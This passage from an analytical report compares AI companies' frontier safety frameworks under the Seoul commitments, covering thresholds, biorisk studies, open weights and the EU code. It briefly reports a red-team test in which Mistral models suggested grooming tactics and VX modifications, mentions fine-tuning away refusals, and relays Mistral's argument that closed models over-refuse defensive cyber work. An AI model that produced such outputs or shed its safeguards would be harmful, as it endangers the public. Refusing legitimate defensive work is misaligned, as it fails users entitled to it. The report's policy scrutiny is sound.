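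If Cohere is right, a threshold could lead a developer to hold back a harmless model because it scores well on biology questions, or to release a dangerous one because it scores badly on an irrelevant test. Discrimination and insecure code, by contrast, are harms that researchers know how to measure and that Cohere's customers must prevent to comply with the regulations they face. A bank, for example, does not benefit when its supplier spends its safety budget on a nuclear-weapons test of doubtful value. The leading companies have admitted to some of the same difficulties. OpenAI, for instance, called its first risk levels speculative.

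Cohere assesses risk in the context where a model is used, which strengthens its case for not setting catastrophic-risk thresholds. A model that runs behind a company's firewall, for employees with named accounts, gives a terrorist much less help than a free chatbot with the same abilities.

Cohere mistakenly treats uncertainty about how likely a harm is as if it were uncertainty about what a model can do. Developers use capability thresholds because they cannot estimate the probability of a biological attack but can measure whether a model corrects a novice's mistakes in a laboratory procedure. Cohere could have run such tests without believing that an attack was likely. Low probability does not explain the omission either, since Cohere's table includes two harms that it rates as unlikely but very serious.

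### What the biorisk studies found

Cohere links its claims about biology to a research review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). The review examined public evidence on the dangers of language models that help people plan an attack and of specialised biological tools that help design a pathogen. Three of its thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, one worked for Mistral AI, and most of the others were at universities.

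They found four studies that had asked people to plan an attack with the help of a language model.

| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students without scientific training | No | Models could make pandemic agents widely accessible |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant benefit |
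| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant benefit |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not reported | Yes | "Minor uplift", with unclear significance |

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed. They found no study linking access to information with the later steps of an attack, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They also judged that biological tools posed limited risk because the tools were unreliable outside simulations, needed expert users and had too little data.

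The review supports Cohere's point about the later steps, but contradicts its claim that existing research "does not systematically compare" language models with other sources such as the internet. Three of the four studies in the review made that comparison.

The negative results are also weaker than they look. A study of 45 people divided into groups can easily miss a moderate benefit, and RAND's researchers called their findings exploratory. None of the studies tested a model newer than Claude 3, which was released in March 2024.

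The larger disagreement between Cohere and the paper it cites is over what to do next. Peppin and colleagues wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to read their findings as a dismissal of the risk. They called for continual assessment of each new generation of models and for better experiments, with proper controls and attention to every step of an attack. Cohere used their paper to justify its policy and agreed in its framework that researchers need better methods, but did not promise to carry out any such assessment of its own models.

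### How later evidence affects the argument

Since then, it has become much harder to argue that the best models pose no immediate biological risk. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer argue this strongly about its own models, and it turned on its stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's long laboratory trial was closer to the research Peppin and colleagues wanted than another planning test would have been, but it did not settle the question.

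Cohere was right that the danger is hard to measure, and two more years of work have not changed that. But this difficulty is a weaker reason not to set catastrophic-risk thresholds than it was when the available studies were mostly reassuring. Anthropic responded to the same uncertainty by adding protections, while Cohere left the subject out of its framework.

Cyberattacks are a bigger problem for Cohere's position. Much of the argument about biology rests on the physical steps between a model's advice and a weapon. A cyberattack may need no laboratory or rare materials, and an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself. Cohere's models are much weaker than Astra, the model that prompted OpenAI's cyber warning in August 2026, but the rise from 3% to 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard shows that Cohere can measure relevant abilities and that they are growing. By Cohere's own standard, offensive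 cyber capability is now a measurable risk, and the company could set a threshold for it without speculating about pandemics.

Cohere's principle should make its list of risks grow as the evidence improves, but to apply it the company would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Stelling and colleagues criticised Cohere for not indicating what would lead it to add weapons or autonomous research to its framework.

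### Comparison with the Seoul text

Cohere does well on several of the commitments. It considers the setting in which people use a model, which fits Commitment I. Its controls on unreleased weights match the security example in Commitment III, and its support for outside research helps meet Commitment V.

Commitment II, in the text archived by AGORA, asks for thresholds for severe risks. Cohere discusses such thresholds to explain why it does not use them. Its bright line is a kind of threshold, and the commitments let companies choose what to base a threshold on. But the bright line does not meet Commitment II, because it compares a model with older models instead of with a limit, so a dangerous model would pass if the previous one was equally dangerous.

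Because Cohere sets no risk threshold, it cannot fully meet Commitment IV either. It promises to hold back a model that has become worse until it fixes the fault, which is firmer than some of the promises in Google's framework. But it does not promise to stop developing a model, or to withhold one permanently, if the model poses a severe risk.

Like Magic, Cohere could have argued that its models were too far behind the frontier to need thresholds yet and named a score or event that would change this. It could also have set a rough threshold and warned that the science behind it was poor. Either approach would have kept most of its argument while giving outsiders something to check. Instead, Cohere rejected the central requirement for frontier models, even though its framework has "Frontier Model" in the title. It did so openly and gave reasons, and readers learn more from that than from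 a vague promise to avoid unacceptable danger.

### Cohere's statements since February 2025

Cohere promised to update its framework as it developed new practices, but its announcement still describes the document as the first published version. *Building trust in AI*, published on 10 December 2025, describes Cohere's wider approach to AI governance, which consists of frameworks, practices and policies for developing and using its models responsibly. It does not seem to have replaced the framework, since Cohere still listed the two separately on its legal page in August 2026.

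According to Cohere's *Trust Center*, the company has also obtained ISO 42001 certification. This international standard covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and does not limit how capable a model may be.

Cohere's public attitude has changed little. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research lab before becoming Cohere's chief AI officer in 2025, called Cohere "a very low drama company" in an interview in The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026). The article contrasts the company's commercial focus with talk of superintelligence elsewhere in the industry.

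### Command A+ and open weights

The way Cohere distributes its models has changed more. On 20 May 2026 it released the weights of Command A+, which it called its most powerful language model yet. The model has 218 billion parameters, of which it uses 25 billion at a time, and a compressed version runs on two Nvidia H100 chips. VentureBeat reports that it was the first model Cohere released under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the software.

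This undermines the ratings in the 2025 table, where Cohere considered malware and child abuse material unlikely because employers control how their staff use the tools. Anyone can download Command A+. A criminal can run it at home or on rented chips, with nobody monitoring its use, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. According to Cohere's documentation, the Usage Policy applies through commercial agreements with customers, while the downloadable version comes under the Apache licence. The page for Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, the most compressed version, showed more than 86,000 downloads in one month.

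The framework has no separate rule for open-weight releases. A model would get the same result on the no-regression test whether Cohere kept it on its own servers or released its weights to the public. G42's security levels at least imply that a model above a threshold must stay closed.

Cohere released Command A+ with little information about its safety. The documentation says the company filtered toxic and harmful content out of the training data, and it includes a heading for the summary of training content that European law requires. The launch post, documentation and model card contain no results for bias, refusals, insecure code or any dangerous capability. The 2024 cards for Command R and Command R+ included BOLD results, and Cohere's framework says the company evaluates new versions with benchmarks of this kind and publishes the results. Cohere may have published results for Command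 A+ elsewhere, but a developer cannot check from these three pages whether the model passed the bright line.

The launch post does contain many comparisons with earlier models. Command A+ scored 85% on a test of agents handling telecoms problems, up from its predecessor's 37%, and improved at spreadsheets, mathematics and translation. Cohere could have added a few rows for the harms listed in its own table with little extra work, since it says it must make those comparisons before every launch.

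Cohere has since extended its open releases to a product where misuse is an obvious concern. Cohere's *North Mini Code* introduces a 30-billion-parameter model as the company's first open-source agentic coding model, which can carry out programming tasks by itself. The no-regression test therefore has no direct predecessor to use as a baseline. Cohere could compare the model with a general one such as Command A+, but a specialised coding agent might refuse just as often and still be far better at writing an attack.

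Cohere does take some dangers of open models seriously. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns businesses that an untrusted model can leak their data even when they run it on their own servers. Like most of the framework, that warning is about protecting the organisation that uses a model. A stranger could also download Cohere's own weights and harm people who are not its customers, but a table of risks in enterprise use places very little emphasis on those people.

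## Mistral AI: no framework by the summit in its own country

Mistral AI, a Paris company that releases the weights of many of its models, published no framework by the deadline, although the summit took place in Paris. Cohere, by contrast, publicly explained why it would not set catastrophic-risk thresholds. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, named Mistral, Meta and xAI among ten signatories that had not publicly fulfilled all of the Seoul commitments.

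Mistral does not seem to have explained why it had no framework by the summit. A shortage of money or staff would be a poor excuse, since Davies (2025) put the company's value at €6 billion and Magic, a far smaller start-up, had written a framework by November 2024. Mistral could have used the Seoul definitions to argue that it had no frontier model to assess, but that would have been awkward for a company whose supporters called it France's answer to OpenAI. Its later statements suggest that the reason was its objection to developers deciding centrally what is safe for everyone else.

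### The documents Mistral offers instead

Mistral does publish rules and commitments on safety. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, quotes a usage policy that forbids customers from creating malware, exploiting vulnerabilities or bypassing safety filters. Mistral's legal page *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to preventive principles in developing, deploying and maintaining its models. This page is closer to a safety framework because it covers Mistral's own conduct as well as its customers'. But neither document covers weapons, loss of control or major cyberattacks, except through the malware ban, which deters only people who have something to lose by breaking it.

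According to ConductAtlas's summary, the model card for Mistral Medium 3.5 makes the organisations that deploy the model primarily responsible for safety measures suited to their use. This is sensible for many ordinary harms, since a hospital and a games studio need different filters, but it works badly for severe risks. Few customers could test whether a model helps people make a nerve agent, and an attacker who downloads the weights also counts as a deployer, so the safeguards would be left to the attacker.

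In August 2026 Mistral also released a safety classifier, a small model that screens text and images. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* reports that it has 3 billion parameters and outperforms models up to seven times its size. The classifier should help developers who want to block harmful content, but anyone who wants that content can leave the classifier out.

### Which commitments Mistral missed

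Mistral may have acted on some of the eight commitments despite the missing framework, because several concern work inside the company that it could have done without telling anyone.

| Seoul commitment | Record at the Paris summit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening pledge: publish a framework | Missed | Mistral published none |
| I: assess risks, including before release | Unknown | Mistral may have tested its models privately |
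| II: set out thresholds, with reasons and examples | Missed | Mistral named no level of severe risk that it would refuse to tolerate |
| III: explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds | Missed | Mistral had rules for users, but no thresholds for its mitigations to meet |
| IV: set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold | Missed | Mistral published no halting condition |
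| V: keep investing in safety | Unknown | Outsiders cannot see the budget |
| VI: assign roles and resources | Unknown | Mistral may have done this internally |
| VII: be transparent about the first six | Missed | The exceptions cover sensitive details, not a whole framework |
| VIII: explain what part outsiders play | Missed | Even a statement that they played none would have been enough |

The Future of Life Institute, which gave Mistral a failing grade in July 2026, also found no commitment to notify governments about dangerous models and no public reports on misuse.

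### Why open weights put all the weight on the check before release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can still fix a safety problem after release. If it discovers in June that a model released in May gives useful weapons advice, it can tighten the filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anthropic's policy in February 2025 relied on these options when safeguards fell short. A company that released the weights in May can only publish a better model and hope that people switch, but people who want to misuse the old model will keep using it.

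An open-weight developer needs thresholds more than a closed one does, and it has to apply them differently. It has to test the model without safeguards and allow for improvements by outsiders, who may add tools or further training for years after release. Google's February 2025 safety margin was meant to last until the next round of testing, but after an open release, further testing can't change the model that was released.

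A company that releases open weights can still have a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta assumes that a competent attacker will change the behaviour of its open-weight models through further training, and it requires its safeguards to withstand that. Mistral could have adopted the same test.

In a case from May 2025, an American AI security company tested two of Mistral's multimodal models. Davies reported that the models gave detailed suggestions for persuading a minor to meet for sex and described ways to modify the nerve agent VX so that it would last longer in the environment. The company had a commercial interest in finding faults, and the text about VX doesn't prove that a novice could make it or that the modifications would work. But a developer with a chemical-weapons threshold has to answer such questions before launch.

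### Mistral's case for releasing models openly

Responding to its failing grade, Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalised open-source work. It argued that businesses using open weights can build in the controls their own setting requires, and that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. It sees open models that outsiders can examine as a check on that power.

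This argument has considerable merit, because outsiders can study open weights without the developer's permission and in ways that a closed company would never allow. But it also supports publishing a framework. Mistral decides privately when a model is safe enough to release, and outsiders can't examine that decision without published thresholds. Examining a model after release can inform the next one, but it comes too late for the model already released.

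Mistral made a more specific argument, about cyber defence, when it previewed its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. It pointed out that defenders often have to reproduce a flaw to prove that it is real. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on a test of this work because they refused to do it, while Large 4 scored 82%. Attackers jailbreak the closed models, so Mistral argues that the refusals hamper defenders more than criminals. It also argues that a security team that relies on a closed provider could lose access during an incident.

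This is a drawback of strict refusals, and a good framework would account for it. But Mistral's argument is about who should have the model, and open weights give it to everyone. Developers can also help defenders by giving them access first, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the cyber mitigations in Meta's framework. Mistral itself did a version of this for three weeks in October.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC in September 2026 that the American argument over AI safety had been a cover for the "negligence" of some competitors (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He said that companies need systems to contain AI agents, which can do unexpected things when they have many tools, and that Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring. This is a serious answer for agents that a customer wants to control, but it does nothing about a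 copy whose owner has turned the monitoring off.

### The release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral said it would test Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities before publishing the weights. The testers would get a version with less moderation and greater cyber abilities. This is good practice, and Commitment VIII asks companies to explain this kind of outside involvement.

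Mistral continued the model's reinforcement learning during those three weeks, however, and its score on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The model released at the end of October was therefore noticeably stronger than the preview. The partners may have tested the final version too, but Mistral does not appear to have said so, or to have said what result would have stopped the release.

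Mistral reported in its release announcement that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three public tests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese open models. Mistral's figure applies to the model as shipped and doesn't measure how much effort it would take to remove the refusals, which matters more for open weights. Removing them would leave a model that, in its preview version, solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of 40 problems from security competitions.

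Mistral could reply that it added little danger, since similar models were already available. Its own charts partly support this. Large 4 scored 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws, while two other open models scored 56% and 57%. If criminals have already downloaded those models, a slightly weaker one changes little. The argument is reasonable, and G42's framework has a roughly similar rule, but it applies only if the other model is clearly below the threshold. Without that condition, each open-weight developer could justify its release by pointing to the previous one, and none would ever have to stop.

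Large 4 also makes it harder for Mistral to say that the Seoul commitments were meant for other companies. In the preview announcement, Mistral ranked the model among the world's top five, counting closed models, on the same cyber index. Mensch told CNBC that the American laboratories' lead was "not extremely large".

### What the EU code requires

By then Mistral had also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI*, an entry in Europe Alternatives' guide to European technology. The code is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who chaired its drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models.

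For those models, the chapter turns much of the Seoul text into detailed obligations. The company must write a safety and security framework and give it to the AI Office, which supervises such models within the European Commission. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks every such company must manage: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires the company to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, decide which are acceptable, and report on each model before it reaches the market. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the company must also name the people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking the risks.

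The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though a company can contest this. Mistral does not seem to have published a total for any of its models, but it has given enough detail about Large 4 for a rough estimate. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took about two months. That comes to roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. To reach the threshold, each chip would have had to average about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is around a fifth of its rated speed for ordinary 16-bit training and a level that large training runs often exceed.

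A second estimate is less decisive. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text, and the preview had 49 billion active parameters, so Mistral would have crossed the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text, but not implausible for a model trained in more than 160 languages. The three extra weeks of reinforcement learning also count towards the total. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold. Its predecessor, Large 3, is a less clear case because it had 41 billion active parameters and would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

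If Large 4 is above the systemic-risk threshold, it doesn't qualify for the AI Act's relaxation of some duties for open-source models, or for the extra time the Act allows for models already on the market in August 2025. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Martino Lena adds that the AI Office still has to work largely with companies' own definitions of what is safe and when they have tested enough.

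The chapter calls for a published summary of the framework only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so Mistral may have given the AI Office a complete but unpublished framework for Large 4. No public framework seems to have appeared. METR listed none in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute found none up to 3 June 2026, and Mistral does not appear to have published one with Large 4. The shutdown mechanisms that Mistral promised in the Paris Call are no substitute for a framework, because the company cannot apply them to weights on other people's computers.

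If Mistral has a private framework, it could keep most of its Seoul promise, nearly two years late, by publishing it without the sensitive details. If it has no framework and Large 4 is above the threshold, it has broken its promise and also has a legal problem.

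## The other signatories without a severe-risk framework

Seven more of the smaller signatories have no framework for severe risks. METR lists five of them (Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Inflection AI) alongside Mistral as companies that have published none. It describes IBM and Samsung separately because each published a different kind of document. Not all seven would agree that they lack a framework, since Zhipu has claimed in a survey that its framework is published, and IBM presented its existing rules as consistent with the Seoul commitments.

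### Zhipu AI and the framework nobody can find

Zhipu, a Beijing start-up now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) ranks it third by market share among Chinese companies selling language models to businesses. By early 2025 it was selling access to its GLM models and had released the weights of some smaller ones. In July 2025 it released the weights of its flagship, GLM-4.5, so, like Mistral, it cannot withdraw its best models once people have downloaded them.

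The evidence on whether Zhipu has published a safety framework is contradictory. In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies to choose the description that best fitted their framework, the lowest option being that they had not published one yet. Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress", and gave the same answer later that year. The institute repeated that answer in its November 2025 indicator on the Seoul commitments, which therefore lists the framework as published. But in the grading sheets for its December index, the institute wrote "No safety framework publicly found" and recommended that Zhipu publicise the full document.

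The indicator seems to rely on Zhipu's own answer. The grading sheets are better evidence because they record what researchers could find. METR found no framework either, and *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Zhipu may have an internal document that it already applies. The survey had no option for a framework that a company had written but not published, which might explain Zhipu's answer but would not make it accurate. Zhipu was not among the five companies that the Future of Life Institute named in July 2026 as having published and updated fuller frameworks.

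In its other answers, from July 2025, Zhipu reported that it could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, and that it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and contacts in government agencies. It also said that before releasing its latest flagship, it had trained the model to perform dangerous tasks in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics, to see how capable it could become. OpenAI and xAI said they had not done this for their current models, though OpenAI had tested versions that did not refuse requests. This kind of test is especially useful for an open-weight developer, because an attacker with the weights can do the same training.

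Zhipu also reported a written policy of promptly telling a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI and xAI had no such policy. The survey defined this threshold as the level of risk at which a company's own framework bars deployment. If Zhipu's answer is accurate, it has two things the Seoul commitments call for, a threshold and a rule against deploying a model that crosses it, but it has not made the threshold public.

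These descriptions come from the company itself, and one of them changed. In July, Zhipu said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) safe and controllable, but preferred not to publish it because its models had not reached that level. By November, it said it had no plan but was working on one. The July explanation was also a poor reason for secrecy, because companies set thresholds in advance so that outsiders can judge those thresholds before a dangerous model exists.

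Outside tests have been of little use for judging a particular GLM model. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests of fifteen models, including four of Zhipu's, by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. CAICT rated nine of the models as medium risk and only four as lower, but it made most of its results anonymous.

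### China's own safety commitments

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are also among the seventeen companies that signed the AI Safety Commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. The three could argue that they had addressed the substance of the Seoul commitments through this domestic agreement. The table compares the Seoul text with the English version of the Chinese commitments in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

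| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Model too dangerous to make safe | No development or deployment | No specific rule |
| Tests before release | Assessment of risks, considering outside evaluations as appropriate | Red-teaming before each release or update, with priority for fields such as healthcare, education and finance |
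| Responsibility | Roles and sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialised teams |
| Open-weight models | No specific rule | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Training data | No specific rule | Protection against data poisoning |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclosure of safety measures, with no set document or date |

The Chinese commitments are stricter than the Seoul ones in a few places. Signatories have to put someone in charge of safety, whereas a company could satisfy Seoul's Commitment VI with a committee. Signatories to the Chinese commitments also have to test updates, which matters because a developer can make a model much more capable without giving it a new name.

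A company could keep all the Chinese commitments without deciding which AI abilities are too dangerous to release. For a hospital chatbot, a "realistic" baseline might be an acceptable rate of wrong answers. The Chinese wording is looser still, and means roughly "baselines that suit actual needs". Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI and not overregulating it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also identifies the Seoul text's greater emphasis on critical thresholds as its main difference from the Chinese commitments.

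The Chinese commitments may still have influenced companies' conduct more than the Seoul commitments did. CAICT asked the signatories for details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk. The Seoul text does not provide for any such follow-up. Singer adds that an earlier pledge by the same alliance became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so companies have reason to take a new one seriously.

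CAICT and several partners presented an expanded version in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) reproduces it in both languages. Companies would now also assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and guard against misuse in high-risk situations. These additions bring it closer to the concerns of the Seoul commitments, but it still has no threshold for severe risks and no halting condition.

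It is unclear how many companies have accepted the additions. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader commented under the article that the new version was a plan for future work and that companies had not yet been asked to sign it. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the original commitments. If so, some Chinese developers were reporting on their safety work at home while the three Seoul signatories had not kept their international promise.

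Chinese companies are also subject to rules that most of their competitors are not. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that China's binding requirements on content labelling and incident reporting give its companies stronger basic accountability in some areas. A voluntary national standard also encourages companies to rate risks by probability and impact. These rules may keep officials well informed, but companies file incident reports after something has gone wrong, and the public cannot learn from them what a company would refuse to release.

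Chinese industry insiders argue in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) that their companies reduce risks in their own way and that others should not judge them by Western standards. This objection is fair for some comparisons, such as tests of offensive content, where standards differ between countries, but it is much weaker here because Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI chose to sign the Seoul commitments and Chinese institutions have adopted the same ideas. Elmgren and colleagues report that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia AI, published a detailed framework for frontier risks in July 2025, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. A Chinese signatory that disliked Anthropic's or OpenAI's approach could have started from that framework.

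### MiniMax and 01.AI

MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the British government's list only three days before the February 2025 Paris summit. If they had agreed to the commitments shortly before that, they could hardly have finished a serious framework in time. That would excuse them for lacking one at the summit, but METR's December survey still listed no framework from either company.

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, had the stronger models. It continued to launch models after the summit, and in January 2025 it released the weights of MiniMax-Text-01, a language model with 456 billion parameters. It also ran video generators and character chatbots. Because it released the weights of such a large model, it had good reason to explain what it tests for before release.

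MiniMax has taken part in safety work with others. A Chinese safety standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names both MiniMax and 01.AI, apparently among its drafters. Two MiniMax employees are also listed as contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. This work counts towards Commitment V, under which companies contribute to emerging standards and best practice, but it doesn't show how MiniMax would handle a dangerous model of its own.

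Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to describe their risks to investors. Even frank disclosures of this kind are a poor substitute for a framework, because a prospectus covers risks to the company, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a shortage of chips. The possibility of a model helping someone make a weapon would appear in it mainly as a risk to the share price, and the company would not have to name a level of danger at which it would stop developing or deploying the model.

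01.AI had a better reason for lacking a severe-risk framework, because its business had changed. The company, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, was known for its Yi models, several of them open-weight. In early January 2025, Lee said it would stop pursuing the largest models and focus on smaller ones and applications. It later built business products around DeepSeek's models. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so a company that had stopped building them would have had little to put in a framework.

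01.AI's name was added about a month after Lee's announcement, so the company seems to have either signed a promise it no longer expected to need or agreed earlier and let its name go forward. Either way, it could easily fix this by publishing a page stating that it trains no frontier models and would write a framework before starting again. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and the page would give outsiders a commitment to hold 01.AI to.

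### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, develops the Falcon models and releases their weights. Its Falcon 3 models, released in December 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters each, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop after some compression. The institute could plausibly have said that none of the Falcon 3 models was a frontier model.

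But a developer in this position needs to do little, as G42, in the same city, showed. G42's framework requires no in-depth testing of a model that scores lower on relevant benchmarks than another developer's clearly safe model. The institute could have published that comparison for a small Falcon model in a page or two and promised to do more if a later model scored higher. This would have been worth doing because the institute cannot recall the weights it releases.

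### Inflection AI and its policy from 2023

Inflection AI, an American start-up, made the chatbot Pi and its own closed models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. Its promise to publish a framework still applies, because Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months later, when its managers already knew about these changes.

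Inflection could offer the unusual defence that it had already published safety policies. Before the 2023 Bletchley summit, the UK government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Inflection was one of seven companies whose policies the government listed that October.

The age of such a document doesn't disqualify it, because companies promised in Seoul to publish a framework unless they already had one, and the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in 2023 counted. The content is a bigger problem, because only one of the nine areas, "responsible capability scaling", is about managing risk as models become more powerful. The others include red-teaming, security, reports of vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material and research on risks. Most of these also appear in the list of good practices at the start of the Seoul commitments, where the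 governments asked for a framework in addition to them. A company could therefore have given excellent answers in eight areas without having thresholds or a halting condition.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also had policies on the British list in 2023, but all three had published separate frameworks by the time of the Paris summit, so they evidently did not think the earlier documents were enough.

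### IBM's summary of its existing rules

IBM met the deadline with a statement on 7 February 2025. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) names the Seoul commitments and explains how the company's governance "aligns with" their core objectives. It describes IBM's ethics principles, its system for tracing where data and models come from, and its October 2024 guide to the responsible use of its Granite models.

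The Granite guide has four steps: preparing data, training and aligning the model, evaluating it and screening for vulnerabilities, and improving it in response to feedback. IBM also offers open models that detect risky prompts and answers. These are useful to a bank or hospital that wants to know what it is buying. IBM is arguably more transparent than several companies that have a framework, because it publishes information about Granite's data sources and training methods.

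The statement gives no account of severe risks. IBM names no dangerous ability that it tests for and no test result that would stop it from releasing a Granite model. It argues that everyone can benefit from AI only if the future of AI is open, and that outsiders who examine open models help to find and fix their weaknesses. As with Mistral, this is a good reason to release most models, but it does not settle which ones IBM would hold back.

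### Samsung's framework for AI on devices

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer electronics. Samsung promises to check the quality and privacy of its data, keep records of each model and test every model for safety. It uses public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and compares the results with those of reference models.

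Samsung's red-teaming process is more specific than some of the frameworks that METR counts. Staff choose which threats to examine, design attacks, and run them in an isolated environment to avoid disrupting the products. The developers then choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or replacing it with a safer one, and the evaluators plan another assessment to check that the weakness is gone. But Samsung does not specify how bad a result must be before it replaces a model, or what it would do if no remedy worked. It also does not mention severe risks such as weapons.

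This scope is narrower than Samsung's Seoul commitment, which covered any frontier model the company might develop, wherever the model ran. The narrow scope is understandable, because a model that fits on a phone is usually much weaker than one in a data centre, and privacy is a central problem for a device that holds someone's messages and photographs.

It is also unclear which promise Samsung was trying to keep. Samsung's *AI Ethics*, a page last updated in June 2026, says that the company joined the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" in May 2024 and fulfilled it partly by announcing the AI Safety Framework. That pledge is separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the page does not mention. The Korea Times (2024) reported that fourteen companies, including Samsung, IBM, Naver and Cohere, made the pledge in Seoul during the same week, and quoted South Korea's science minister describing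 it as a commitment to responsible development and the sharing of benefits. In the part of the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2024), companies promise services that improve daily life, especially for vulnerable people, and that suit local cultures. A framework for safe phones and appliances fits that pledge fairly well. Samsung may have confused the two documents, or may never have meant its framework as a response to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

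### Why METR lists IBM and Samsung apart

In a March 2025 footnote, METR called the IBM and Samsung documents "similar" to the twelve frameworks it compared and said they responded to the Seoul commitments, but it left them out of the comparison. In its index, METR explains that it left out IBM's because the company summarised its existing governance "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". For Samsung, METR notes only that the framework is for on-device AI.

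One could object that METR is inconsistent in including Cohere. In its December 2025 survey, METR found only four of its nine elements in Cohere's framework, and capability thresholds were not among them. A generous reader might find nearly as many in Samsung's five pages, which also describe regular evaluations and a team in charge.

The distinction between Cohere and the other two companies, IBM and Samsung, is still defensible, though the gap is narrower than METR's lists suggest. Cohere explained why it does not set catastrophic-risk thresholds and gave a rule for when a model may launch, and readers can dispute both. IBM and Samsung give no position on severe risks.

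### Having safety practices and keeping the promise

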